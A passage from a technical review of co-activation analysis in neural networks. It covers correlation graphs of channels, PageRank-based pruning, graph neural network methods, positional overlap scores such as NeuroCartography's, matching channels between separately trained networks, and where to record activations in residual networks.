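Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) set out the version of this procedure that later work on co-activation graphs builds on in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*. They reduce each channel to its mean, then calculate the correlation between every pair of neurons in the network, including pairs from different layers. They use Spearman correlation because they don't expect the relations to be linear. The output neurons, one for each class, are also nodes in the graph, so a class can belong to the same community as hidden channels.

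They keep only correlations above 0.3, a threshold they chose by trial, aiming to leave only clear positive correlations without breaking the graph into separate pieces. Random error is unlikely to produce correlations this large. If the analysis used all 10,000 test images, the correlation between two unrelated neurons would typically differ from zero by only about 0.01. Shared responses to something simple, such as an image's contrast, could still push many pairs above 0.3.

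Horta and colleagues analysed three networks. The MNIST network has two convolutional and three fully connected layers, the Fashion MNIST network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they report an accuracy above 97% for both. For CIFAR-10 they used the deeper MobileNetV2, which has 19 residual blocks and reached 94.43%. They recorded the output of the last 1×1 convolution in each block, so the scores depend on whether that point comes before or after the residual addition. The resulting graph has 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, about 2.3% of the 8,046,066 possible pairs. Each node has 92 edges on average.

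They searched for communities with the Louvain algorithm. In their version, a higher resolution setting gives fewer, larger communities. Some other programs do the opposite, so anyone repeating the analysis should check which convention their program uses. The table shows only the classes in each community, separated by semicolons.

| Dataset | Resolution | Classes in each community | Modularity |
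|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Default | T-shirt/top, pullover, coat, shirt; trouser, dress; sandal, sneaker, bag, ankle boot | not given |
| Fashion MNIST | Increased | T-shirt/top, pullover, coat, shirt, trouser, dress; sandal, sneaker, bag, ankle boot | 0.474 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 (default) | deer, dog, horse; frog, bird, cat; airplane, ship, truck, automobile | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | deer, dog, horse, frog, bird, cat; airplane, ship, truck, automobile | 0.489 |

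Ten runs at the default resolution on CIFAR-10 all gave the same communities. The separation of animals from vehicles is also unlikely to be luck, since randomly dividing the ten classes into groups of three, three and four would put the four vehicles together only once in 210 times. The modularity values are less convincing, because two different divisions of the CIFAR-10 graph are reported with the same modularity to three decimal places. Such a match would be rare, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

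Horta and colleagues interpret the communities as evidence that the graph reflects what the network has learned, which is plausible for the classes. But the result doesn't show that pooling the hidden channels was necessary. A picture of a truck probably also raises the network's score for "automobile", so the ten output neurons alone might give the same split between animals and vehicles. The result also doesn't show that the animal communities contain channels for animal parts. They consider this plausible but write that it needs a more rigorous evaluation.

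The borders between communities also need caution. In a drawing of the Fashion MNIST graph, the node for "bag" lies near the community of tops and coats, but the Louvain algorithm assigned it to the community with the shoes. Horta and colleagues suggest that "bag" sits between the two and that an algorithm allowing overlapping communities might describe it better.

### The pruning test

Horta and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's place in the graph predicts its importance to the network. They compared a node's degree D(i), the total weight of its edges, with its PageRank:

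PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d Σ Aᵢⱼ PR(j)/D(j)

Here N is the number of nodes, Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j, and the sum runs over the neighbours j of node i. The damping factor d is a constant between 0 and 1. The calculation starts with a value of 1 for every node and repeats until no value changes by more than 0.001.

Horta and colleagues removed the neuron with the highest value from both the network and the graph, measured the accuracy, and repeated the process. They then did the same starting from the lowest value. With PageRank, accuracy in all three networks fell sharply when they removed the highest-ranked neurons first, and stayed stable for longer when they began with the lowest. Degree gave no consistent pattern. Removing high-degree neurons greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, the opposite happened on Fashion MNIST, and the order made little difference on MNIST.

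This test is better controlled than Gross and Spieker's later experiment with the taxi, because it compares high-ranked neurons with low-ranked ones. But it lacks a comparison with random removal, and it mixes layers of different sizes. Removing one of a few dozen channels in an early layer may do more harm than removing one of several hundred in a later layer. If PageRank happens to be higher in narrow layers, it could predict damage without identifying important channels. Comparing neurons only with others in the same layer, as Hod and colleagues do, would rule this out.

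The contrast between the two measures is also surprising, because PageRank in an undirected graph is exactly proportional to degree when d = 1, and the two usually give similar rankings at the common setting of d = 0.85. Horta and colleagues point out that a node with a low degree can still have a high PageRank, but that would have to happen often to produce opposite results. The software they used is one possible explanation. They stored the graph in Neo4j, a database that gives every edge a direction, and a PageRank calculation that follows those directions can differ greatly from degree. The advantage of PageRank over degree is uncertain until someone repeats the test and makes clear how the calculation treats edge direction.

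### Using several nodes per filter

Horta and colleagues note that their community and centrality results depend on the 0.3 threshold, which they suggest choosing with a better understanding of how the correlations are distributed. They also note that average pooling discards spatial information. To address this, they propose, but did not test, using several nodes per filter to represent "all possible slices" of the image that the filter covers.

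Using one node per position would bring back the problems of position-neurons, so a coarse grid is more practical. Dividing each feature map into four equal regions would increase the MobileNetV2 graph to about 16,000 nodes and 129 million pairs. With 16 regions, it would have about 64,000 nodes and 2 billion pairs.

The benefit comes from separating relations that a pooled score mixes together. If a map has K equal regions, its mean is the average of the K regional means. The covariance between the means of channels a and b is therefore

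cov(a, b) = (1/K²) Σᵣ Σₛ cov(aᵣ, bₛ)

where r and s run over the regions. With four regions, the sum has 16 terms. Only four of them compare the two channels in the same region, and the other 12 compare different parts of the image. Two channels that respond to the same object and two that respond to different objects in the same scene can thus have equal pooled scores. With several nodes per filter, the analyst can look at the four matching pairs on their own.

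The extra nodes also bring new problems:

- Regions of the same channel share a filter, so they may correlate strongly and form a community for each channel. Leaving out the edges between them prevents this.
- Each regional mean covers fewer positions and is noisier than the mean of the whole map. Many correlations would probably shrink, and a threshold of 0.3 could break the graph apart. Keeping the same share of pairs, such as the strongest 2.3%, makes the old and new graphs easier to compare.

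### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network has a similar problem, because its input is itself a graph and each hidden unit gives one number for every node. The input might consist of research papers linked by citations, for example, with the network predicting each paper's field. In a common design, each layer combines a node's vector with those of its neighbours:

hᵥ = ReLU(W Σ eᵥᵤ hᵤ / √(dᵥdᵤ))

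The sum runs over node v and its neighbours u. The vector hᵤ is node u's vector from the layer below, eᵥᵤ is the weight of the link between v and u, dᵥ and dᵤ are the numbers of links at v and u, and W contains the learned weights. Every node uses the same W, just as every position in a feature map uses the same filter.

Raj and Mileo, in *Towards Semantic Understanding of GNN Layers Embedding with Functional Semantic Activation Mapping*, adapt Horta and colleagues' graph to graph neural networks. Their method, FSAM, treats each node of the input as a separate row in the activation table instead of pooling over nodes, then calculates Spearman correlations between the layer's 32 units across all nodes. This is like using every position of a feature map as a row. Here too, the rows are not independent, because linked nodes share much of their input.

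Raj and Mileo trained networks with one to four layers to see how depth affects the units. They report that units in deeper networks are less specialised, and that the sets of units responding to different classes overlap more. They attribute this to oversmoothing, in which repeated mixing with neighbours makes the nodes' vectors increasingly alike. The table shows their results for two graphs, one linking products that people buy together on Amazon and the other linking computer scientists who have written papers together.

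| Layers | Amazon Photos: accuracy, correlation | Amazon Computers: accuracy, correlation | Coauthor CS: accuracy, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95%, 0.681 | 89%, 0.683 | 98%, 0.589 |
| 2 | 96%, 0.650 | 91%, 0.630 | 97%, 0.756 |
| 3 | 94%, 0.752 | 88%, 0.785 | 96%, 0.819 |
| 4 | 93%, 0.780 | 86%, 0.917 | 95%, 0.834 |

The four-layer networks have the lowest accuracy and the highest correlation in all three datasets, but it is unclear what the correlation measures. A note describes it as the relation between FSAM's measures and accuracy. Elsewhere, Raj and Mileo treat it as the overlap between units' activations, or as the relation between the similarity of two classes and the number of mistakes. If the last description is right, a higher value means that overlap predicts mistakes better, not that there is more overlap.

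In the one-layer network for Coauthor CS, machine learning, data mining, language processing and AI form one class community, while programming languages and software engineering belong to another. In the four-layer network, AI has its own community, and machine learning shares one with robotics and programming languages. On PubMed, a graph of medical papers, the classes stay in the same communities at every depth.

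The mistake counts reported with these communities appear to contain errors. The two Amazon datasets differ in size, yet their counts are identical at three of the four depths (452, 410 and 406). For Amazon Computers, mistakes fall from 452 with one layer to 406 with four, although accuracy drops from 89% to 86%. The correlations also call for caution, because mixing with neighbours leaves fewer independent rows in the table, so correlations between unrelated units are further from zero in deeper networks. A comparison with untrained networks of the same depth would show how much of the change this explains. Oversmoothing is well established, but FSAM's evidence that units lose their specialisation is weak.

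*ActiMine-GNN*, a follow-up method by Raj and Mileo, pools over nodes because it classifies whole graphs and needs numbers that describe each one. It sets a threshold for each hidden unit and marks the nodes where the unit's activation exceeds that threshold. It then searches for sets of units that are often active at the same node, and calculates the share of each graph's nodes where the whole set is active. A small decision tree uses these shares to imitate the network's predictions.

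Raj and Mileo tested the resulting rules by rerunning the network on only the nodes that the rules highlighted. Rules from the second layer kept only 15–18% of the nodes, yet the prediction stayed the same for 94% of synthetic graphs, 91% of molecules tested against HIV and 88% of molecules tested for entry into the brain. The synthetic result is the strongest evidence because the two classes there are equally common. In the molecule datasets, 80% and 76% of the examples belong to one class, so a network could often repeat its prediction by favouring that class. Raj and Mileo also chose, for each graph, whichever way of selecting nodes gave the best result, which inflates all three figures.

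ActiMine-GNN compares units at each node before it pools, whereas Horta and colleagues pool each channel before they compare. Pooling first loses the information about whether two units are active at the same nodes. If two units are each active at half of a graph's nodes, each one's share is 50% whether they are active at the same nodes or entirely different ones. The share of nodes where both are active is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

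## Comparing channels position by position

A positional score compares two channels' feature maps position by position before combining the results, so it can show whether the channels respond to the same part of an image. This makes it suitable for checking whether they detect the same thing. A pooled score cannot show where in an image the channels respond together, but it is suitable for checking whether two features appear in the same images.

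### Three positional scores

Take two channels, a and b, whose maps have the same size. With an activity threshold t, Jaccard overlap works as it does in a fully connected layer, except that each combination of an image and a position is one case:

J = (cases where both a and b exceed t) / (cases where at least one exceeds t)

The analyst can calculate J from counts pooled over all images, which gives more weight to images with large active areas, or calculate J for each image and average the results.

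Image-position correlation is the Pearson correlation over the same cases, so every position of every image is a row in the activation table. Its covariance has two parts:

total covariance = covariance of the image means + average covariance within an image

A mean-pooled score measures the covariance of the image means. The covariance within images shows whether the channels are high at the same positions. A high correlation can come from either, so it helps to report them separately. The rows are not independent, as in any table with one row per position.

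Neither score takes account of which positions are neighbours. Scrambling the positions of both maps in the same way would leave both scores unchanged, and two responses one position apart count the same as two at opposite corners. A shift-tolerant score corrects this by sliding one map over the other and keeping the best match:

S = highest score between a and b shifted by d, over all displacements d of at most D positions along each axis

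Zeros fill the positions that the shift leaves empty. The score inside the formula can be either Jaccard overlap or correlation.

### Examples on 2×2 maps

The table compares the scores for three invented pairs of channels on four images. It uses a threshold of zero for Jaccard overlap and a single displacement for all four images.

- **Opposite corners.** One channel responds only in the top left, with strengths of 1, 2, 0 and 3. The other responds only in the bottom right, with the same strengths.
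- **Identical.** Both channels respond with a strength of 1 at the same position, which changes from image to image.
- **One corner ahead.** One channel's response, with a strength of 1, moves clockwise by one corner per image. The other channel's response is always one corner further on.

| Pair | Pooled correlation, using the mean | Jaccard overlap | Image-position correlation | Shift-tolerant overlap, D = 1 |
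|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite corners | 1 | 0 | −0.19 | 1 |
| Identical | undefined | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One corner ahead | undefined | 0 | −0.33 | 0.2 |

The opposite corners could be the head and tail of an animal that always faces the same way. The image means of the two channels rise and fall together, which contributes 0.078 to the covariance. Within each image, one channel is high where the other is zero, which contributes −0.219. Dividing the total of −0.141 by the variance of 0.734 gives the correlation of −0.19.

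For the identical pair, every map has a mean of 0.25, so computing the pooled correlation requires dividing by zero. The maximum, the two norms and the count are also constant, so none of the five common reductions would work. Real channels rarely have exactly constant means, but a channel that covers a similar area in every image has a nearly constant one, so noise dominates its pooled score.

Image-position correlation is a poor way to detect channels that avoid each other. Suppose each of two channels is active at one position of a 13×13 map, always with the same strength and never at the same position as the other. Their correlation is −1/168, or about −0.006, which is hard to distinguish from the zero correlation of unrelated channels.

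### Allowing for small shifts

*Deep Co-occurrence Feature Learning for Visual Object Recognition* (Shih, Yeh and colleagues, 2017) presents a network layer that computes a shift-tolerant score for two channels. For each possible offset between the channels' maps of an image, the layer multiplies their activations position by position and adds up the products. The score is the highest of these sums. With the layer added, accuracy at identifying 200 bird species rose from 70.4% to 83.6% for VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and from 73.3% to 85.8% for a 152-layer residual network. The gains suggest that pairs of parts carry useful information about the species. But training adapted the channels to the new layer, so the result may not apply to channels in an ordinary network.

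Two changes make this score more suitable for co-activation analysis. The original score is not normalised, so strong activations raise it regardless of how well the maps match. For example, the opposite-corner pair would score 1, 4, 0 and 9 on its four images. Dividing by √(Σa² · Σb²) keeps the score between 0 and 1 for activations after a ReLU.

The original also allows any offset, so a response at the top of the image can match one at the bottom. *Co-Occurrence of Deep Convolutional Features for Image Search* (Forcen, Pagola and colleagues, 2020) instead counts a co-occurrence only when two activations exceed a threshold and lie within a set distance of each other. In one demonstration on VGG-16's last pooling layer, where one step corresponds to 32 pixels, the limit was four positions, or 128 pixels, in each direction.

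Forcen and colleagues criticise the earlier layer because it is slow and discards location. Their own method records, at each position where a channel is active, the combined nearby activation of all other channels. It is fast because it runs as an ordinary convolution, but scoring each pair requires keeping the other channels separate. The score S defined above therefore combines these two published ideas and is not an established measure.

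The analyst must also decide whether to use one displacement for all images or the best one for each. A shared displacement tests whether one channel responds at a fixed offset from the other. It fits the opposite corners perfectly, but the one-corner-ahead pair scores only 0.2 because its offset has a different direction in every image. Choosing the best displacement for each image would raise this score to 1. This tolerates changes in an object's pose but also produces more matches by chance.

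Suppose two unrelated channels are each active at one random position of a 13×13 map. They are active at the same position in 0.6% of images. If one channel can be shifted by up to D positions along each axis, and the best shift is chosen separately for each image, they match in 4.8% of images with D = 1 and in 12% with D = 2. On a 2×2 map with D = 1, they always match. D should therefore be small compared with the map, and any null model should include the same search for the best shift.

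### NeuroCartography's two-stage grouping

Park and colleagues (2021) applied positional overlap to InceptionV1, a full-sized image classifier with nine Inception modules. They did this in NeuroCartography, an interactive system that groups channels and draws maps of them. InceptionV1's five highest-scoring classes include the correct one for 89.5% of images. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Park and colleagues call channels "neurons" and group only channels in the same layer.

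The grouping has two stages. The first finds the 200 images on which each channel's maximum activation is highest, and groups channels whose sets of images have a high Jaccard overlap. If two channels share 100 of their 200 images, the overlap is 100/300, or 0.33. This stage can put a channel for cars together with one for roads, because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The second and main stage therefore compares feature maps position by position. It marks every position with an activation above zero and calculates the Jaccard overlap between channels' marked positions in each image.

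NeuroCartography uses min-hashing to avoid comparing all pairs of channels. In the first stage, a hash function puts all images in a random order, and a channel's min-hash is the earliest image in its set. The probability that two channels have the same min-hash equals the Jaccard overlap s of their sets, because any image in the combined set is equally likely to come first, and the min-hashes match only if that image belongs to both sets. The main stage does the same with marked positions instead of images.

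Each channel receives b × r min-hashes, divided into b bands of r. Two channels enter the same bucket if all r values agree in at least one band. One band agrees with probability sʳ, so the probability of sharing a bucket is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

The table shows this probability for the settings that Park and colleagues chose.

| Jaccard overlap s | First stage (r = 3, b = 2,000) | Main stage, one image (r = 15, b = 20) |
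|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The first stage is lenient, because an overlap of 0.1 means that two channels share only about 36 of their 200 images. The main stage is much stricter for a single image, with a steep rise between 0.7 and 0.9.

However, the main stage samples up to 100 images for each preliminary group and puts two channels together if they share a bucket on any one of them. If two channels' maps overlap by 0.6 on all 100 images, the probability that they share a bucket is about 0.9% for each image, but about 61% for at least one of the 100, assuming the images are independent. The effective threshold is closer to 0.6 than to 0.8 for pairs with consistent overlap. A single image with an overlap of 0.9 is also nearly enough to put two channels together, even if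 their maps hardly overlap elsewhere. Park and colleagues tried between 50 and 200 sampled images and saw little change in the results, so such pairs may be uncommon.

The threshold of zero causes a separate problem because it counts faint activations the same as strong ones. If two unrelated channels are each active at random in a fraction p of positions, their expected overlap is about p/(2 − p). This is 0.33 when p = 0.5 and 0.82 when p = 0.9. An overlap of 0.82 gives the channels about a 64% chance of sharing a bucket on a single image. Broadly active channels can therefore be grouped together without detecting the same thing. A higher threshold, such as one that keeps each channel's strongest 5% of activations, would reduce this risk.

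Hashing is also unnecessary for many analyses. Comparing all pairs in a layer of 512 channels on 100 images with 14×14 maps takes about 2.6 billion yes-or-no comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle. Exact scores remove the randomness of the buckets and let the analyst try several thresholds. In Park and colleagues' runs, calculating the feature maps took about five hours for each of two passes, while every other step took less than an hour.

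The first stage grouped curve detectors for different angles, and the main stage separated them because they are active at different positions. An analyst who wants one group for all curves would prefer the first-stage result, while an analyst looking for duplicate channels would prefer the main-stage result. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which presents another visual tool for explaining networks, points out that concepts found in this way depend on the layer. Channels that detect dog faces in two different layers belong to separate groups.

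### Its map of related channels

NeuroCartography also gives each channel a vector, called an embedding, so that channels for related concepts lie close together. For each image, the method lists all channels that have the image among their top 200. It shuffles the list and takes neighbouring channels as related pairs. The number of pairs then grows in proportion to the number of channels, rather than its square. Training lowers this quantity for each related pair i and j:

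−log σ(Vᵢ · Vⱼ)

Here V is a channel's vector and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so the quantity falls as the two vectors grow more alike. Minimizing this quantity alone could give every channel the same long vector. The method therefore draws ten random channels for each pair and pushes their vectors away from both members. The UMAP algorithm then reduces the vectors to two dimensions for display.

This embedding compares channels by the images they both respond to and ignores position within those images, so channels for cars and roads should lie close together even though the main grouping separates them. It can also relate channels in different layers. In one corner of the map, far from everything else, Park and colleagues found watermark channels from several layers. Watermarks appear on pictures of all kinds, so these channels respond together but have little connection to channels for any particular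 content.

A user can also select a group and follow its effects through later layers. The system sets every activation in the group's maps to 1 and runs the rest of the network. Activating a group for dog faces activated later groups for furry dog faces and for several breeds. This shows what the connections can transmit, but a map filled with ones is unlike most real feature maps, so the same path may matter less for photographs.

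### What the human raters tested

Park and colleagues asked 244 online workers to judge the groups, some found by NeuroCartography and others selected by hand. Each task showed example image patches for a set of six channels. Either five came from one group and the sixth was random, or all six were random. Workers marked the channels that they thought belonged together and gave the group a short label. The study collected 3,374 judgements on 99 sets.

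| Measure | NeuroCartography | Selected by hand | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders wrongly included | 11.8% | 6.1% | 30.6% for random sets |
| Separation of members from intruders (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.50 for chance |
| Similarity of workers' labels | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 between different sets |

The AUC is the probability that workers include a true member more often than an intruder. The automatic groups did nearly as well as those selected by hand, and workers described them fairly consistently. The 30.6% for random sets shows how readily people find patterns among unrelated patches.

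The study does not show that comparing positions improved the groups, because workers never judged the groups from the first stage alone, which uses only shared images. The intruders also came from anywhere in the rest of the network. Some were probably easy to spot because patches for early layers, such as edges or colours, look different from patches for late layers. Intruders from the same layer, with similar top images but different active positions, would test the main stage directly.

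Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot split a channel that responds to several unrelated things. For example, one channel in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If it overlaps strongly with a cat channel on one sampled image, the method puts the whole channel in the cat group.

### Matching channels between networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had earlier used image-position correlation in *Convergent Learning* to test whether separately trained networks learn the same features. They trained four copies of a design based on AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, from different random starting weights. All four reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%.

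Li and colleagues ran the networks on ImageNet's validation images and correlated channels over all images and positions. Each channel in the first layer contributed 55×55 = 3,025 values per image. The correlations within a network form an ordinary co-activation matrix, and those between networks show whether a channel in one has a counterpart in the other.

Li and colleagues matched channels in two ways. One method pairs each channel in the first network with its most highly correlated channel in the second, so several channels can share a partner. The other makes one-to-one pairs with the highest possible total correlation. The methods agreed for most channels that had a strong match. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. They suggest that networks may use different numbers of channels for the same features. If one network has six channels for faces and another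 has five, a one-to-one method must pair the sixth with something almost unrelated.

Many channels had no close counterpart. The table shows the share of channels in one network that did not correlate above 0.5 with any channel in the same layer of another network.

| Convolutional layer | Channels | Without a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
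| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Correlation captures only linear relations, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures any kind of statistical dependence between two activations. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. The choice of score therefore seems to matter little for the strongest matches, though this result is less informative about weak matches.

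They also tested whether several channels together could predict a channel in the other network. They used a 1×1 convolution, which predicts each channel as a weighted sum of the other network's channels at the same position. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero. On average, 4.7 channels were enough for a fairly accurate prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 were enough in the second. The two networks thus seem to have small groups of channels that cover similar features but divide them differently.

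The predictions were poor in the last three layers, and it is unclear whether the networks really differed there. In the fourth layer, a mild penalty reduced the prediction error from 0.478 to 0.423. The model without the penalty could have used the same weights, so its higher error suggests that training did not find the best ones. Li and colleagues also raise this possibility.

Weak matches might also occur because two networks detect the same object at slightly different positions. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence against this in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. They developed a distance between whole convolutional layers that allows one network's maps to shift relative to the other's. When they tried all shifts for pairs of layers, the best shifts were typically close to zero. But each comparison used one shift for the whole layer,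 so individual channels could still be offset in different directions. A shift-tolerant score for each pair of channels would test for such offsets.

Williams and colleagues also show that measures treating every position as a separate neuron cannot distinguish ordinary images from images whose pixels have all been scrambled in the same way. These measures also need more data. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the distance based on separate positions was still rising, while the convolutional version had come closer to its final value with fewer images.

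*Agent Embeddings* (2018) applied Li and colleagues' method to small networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. The successful networks had more similar representations than the unsuccessful ones, even though their actions differed. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) and *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) later re-examined how far separately trained networks agree.

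### Layers of different resolution

Li and colleagues compare only channels in the same layer, and NeuroCartography also groups channels only within a layer. To compute a positional score between channels in different layers, the analyst usually has to resize one of the maps. In Li and colleagues' networks, the maps are 55×55 in the first layer, 27×27 in the second and 13×13 in the last three.

Enlarging the smaller map lowers the overlap for small features. Each position in a 13×13 map becomes about 18 positions in a 55×55 map. If a first-layer channel is active at one position and a third-layer channel is active only at the matching position, their overlap is about 1/18, or 0.06, even though they agree as well as the resolution allows. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, spreads the response further. With a threshold of zero, it marks about 72 positions as active,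 and the overlap falls to about 0.01. Enlarging also adds many rows to the activation table without adding information.

A similar mismatch arises when researchers compare channels with labelled objects. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey, describes Network Dissection, which calculates the Jaccard overlap between a channel's active region and a mask showing where a concept appears in the image. It counts the channel as a detector for the concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. An overlap of 0.04 would be very low for two maps from the same layer, but a coarse map can rarely match a pixel-by-pixel mask closely, so researchers should not reuse a threshold from one kind of comparison for another.

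Shrinking the larger map avoids the extra rows, but averaging and taking the maximum have the same weaknesses here as when they pool a whole channel. For example, averaging turns a response of 8 at one of 18 positions into 0.44, which is lost if the threshold is 1.

Resizing in either direction can also misalign the maps. Ordinary resizing stretches a map from edge to edge, which does not match how the network's layers place their positions. AlexNet reduces its maps with two rounds of 3×3 max pooling that move two positions at a time. This centres the first column of the 13×13 map on column 4 of the 55×55 map, whereas resizing would centre it on about column 2.6. The error is zero in the middle of the image and grows to 1.4 columns at both sides, which is enough to separate two small responses completely.

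Applying the network's own pooling steps to the larger map aligns it with the smaller one, but the pooling windows overlap, so one strong response can mark up to four positions in the smaller map. Another option is to convert all positions to coordinates on the input image, as *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* does, and compare responses by their distance in pixels.

Even with perfect alignment, the channels respond to regions of different sizes. In AlexNet, a first-layer activation depends on an area 11 pixels wide, and a third-layer activation on one 99 pixels wide. A third-layer channel can therefore respond to a detail up to 44 pixels from the centre of its region, or nearly three steps on the 13×13 map. A shift-tolerant score with D = 3 would allow for this. But if the best displacement is chosen separately for each image, two unrelated channels that each respond at a single position would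 match in about 22% of images.

An analyst can check how much of a low score comes from resizing by shrinking a channel's map to the size of the smaller layer, enlarging it again and scoring it against the original. If a channel's overlap with its own resized copy is only 0.3, an overlap of 0.25 with a channel in a later layer may be a strong match. For a graph that covers many layers, it is often more practical to use pooled scores between layers, as Horta and colleagues do, and positional scores only within a layer. The two kinds of edge then need separate thresholds, because a pooled correlation of 0.3 and a positional overlap of 0.3 do not represent equally strong relations.

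## Where to record in a residual network, and how to remove inherited correlation

A residual block runs its input through its own layers, called the branch, and adds the result to the input. The running sum that passes from block to block is the residual stream. A channel has several different values within a block, so the analyst has to choose a recording point, the place in the computation where the program reads the activations. After each addition, a channel still contains what earlier blocks put there, so two channels can correlate strongly at that point even if the block's own layers did nothing to relate them.

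### Four places to record

Alt, Weickert and Peter (2020), in *Translating Diffusion, Wavelets, and Regularisation into Residual Networks*, write a block with two convolutional layers as a single formula. With x for the input, it is

output = σ₂(x + W₂σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

W₁ and W₂ are the convolutions, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ₁ and σ₂ are activation functions, both ReLU in the original residual network. The table lists the recording points from the inside of the formula outwards. The last column gives the number of channels in an early block of the 50-layer network, where each branch has one more layer than the formula shows.

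| Recording point | Part of the formula | Possible values | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the branch | σ₁(W₁x + b₁) | zero or positive | 64 |
| Branch output | W₂σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ | any | 256 |
| Sum before ReLU | x + branch output | any | 256 |
| Sum after ReLU | σ₂(sum) | zero or positive | 256 |

In networks with batch normalisation, the branch output is the value after the last normalisation step, because that is the value the block adds.

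Suppose channel A enters a block at 0.8 and its branch output is −1.1. The ReLU turns the sum, −0.3, into 0. Channel B enters at 2.0, its branch output is 0.1, and it leaves at 2.1. After the ReLU, B looks active and A does not, although the block changed A far more. The two points in the branch are therefore better for studying what a block computes, and the sums for studying what the next block receives. Ordinary recording software can miss the sums because the addition is often not a separate layer.

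Channel numbers also match between some recording points but not others. Channel 7 of the branch output goes into channel 7 of the sum. Channel 7 inside the branch has no special connection to either, because the last convolution mixes all 64 inner channels.

### Original and pre-activation blocks

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved batch normalisation and ReLU to the start of the branch, a design they call pre-activation. Nothing follows the addition, so the stream at a later block L is exactly the stream at an earlier block l plus every branch output in between:

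x_L = x_l + F_l + F_{l+1} + … + F_{L−1}

These blocks have no separate points before and after a final ReLU, except in the last block of the network, where an extra activation step follows the addition.

In the original design, the ReLU after each addition sets negative sums to zero, so the formula holds only approximately. Kaiming He and colleagues monitored these sums and found that, after some training, they were more often above zero, where the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Truncation was more frequent in networks with about 1,000 layers. In a 1,001-layer network on CIFAR-10, the pre-activation design reduced the test error from 7.61% to 4.92%.

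The same experiments show why branch outputs need both signs. When each branch ended in a ReLU just before the addition, blocks could only increase values in the residual stream, and the error of a 110-layer network rose from 6.61% to 7.84%. Negative branch outputs are a normal part of the computation, and discarding them loses the cases in which a block lowers a channel's value.

Negative values also make thresholds harder to choose. After a ReLU, zero means that the channel passes nothing on, so it is a natural threshold for counting a channel as active. The stream of a pre-activation network has no such natural zero. The next branch first normalises each channel and then applies a ReLU. If the channel has mean m and standard deviation s, and the normalisation has a positive scale γ and a shift β, the channel passes the ReLU only when

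x > m − βs/γ

For example, a normally distributed channel with m = 2, s = 1, γ = 1 and β = −0.5 has an effective threshold of 2.5. The channel exceeds this threshold in 31% of cases but exceeds zero in 98%. For two unrelated channels of this kind, the expected Jaccard overlap is about 0.96 with a threshold of zero and 0.18 with the threshold the network applies.

For a branch output, zero instead separates cases where the block raises the channel from cases where it lowers it. In the original block, a threshold of zero marks the same positions before and after the final ReLU. But if most sums entering that ReLU are positive, as He and colleagues observed, the threshold may mark nearly every position. Correlation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where zero lies.

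### Shortcuts that change the channels

The shortcut is the path that carries the input around the branch. In most blocks it is an identity shortcut, which leaves the input unchanged, so each channel keeps its index. At the start of a new stage, the network usually halves the width and height of the feature maps and doubles the number of channels, so the input no longer has the right shape to be added to the branch's output.

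*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* compares two ways of adjusting the skip connection when the number of channels increases. Zero-padding keeps the existing channels and fills the new ones with zeros, so old channels keep their numbers and each new channel starts with only its branch output. A learned projection uses a 1×1 convolution to make each outgoing channel a weighted sum of all incoming ones, so channel 7 after the projection is no more closely tied to channel 7 before it than to any other channel.

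The choice hardly affected accuracy. A 34-layer network had an ImageNet error of 25.03% with zeros and 24.52% with projections wherever the number of channels increased. He and colleagues used zeros in their CIFAR-10 networks and projections in their 50-, 101- and 152-layer ImageNet networks, so an analyst can tell which one a network uses from its code but not from the name "ResNet".

Between projections, the same channel appears after every block. Recording the sum after each of the 50-layer network's 16 blocks gives 15,104 columns, but only 3,840 distinct stream channels. These repeated columns differ slightly, unlike the exact copies in DenseNet, so a simple check for duplicates won't find them.

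### How much correlation the stream carries forward

Let xₐ and x_b be the values of two channels in the incoming stream, and fₐ and f_b their branch outputs. Before any ReLU, the outgoing values are yₐ = xₐ + fₐ and y_b = x_b + f_b. Their covariance has four terms:

cov(yₐ, y_b) = cov(xₐ, x_b) + cov(xₐ, f_b) + cov(fₐ, x_b) + cov(fₐ, f_b)

- The stream–stream term, cov(xₐ, x_b), was already there when the block began.
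- The two stream–branch terms measure whether the block changes one channel in step with the existing value of the other.
- The branch–branch term, cov(fₐ, f_b), measures whether the block changes both channels together.

The same equation holds for mean-pooled channels, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. It does not hold for the maximum or the norms, because the sum and its parts can peak at different positions.

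Suppose every stream channel starts with a variance of 1, and each block adds an independent branch output with a variance of 0.25. After n blocks, a channel's variance is 1 + 0.25n, and its covariance with its own starting value is still 1. The correlation between the two is

r = 1/√(1 + 0.25n)

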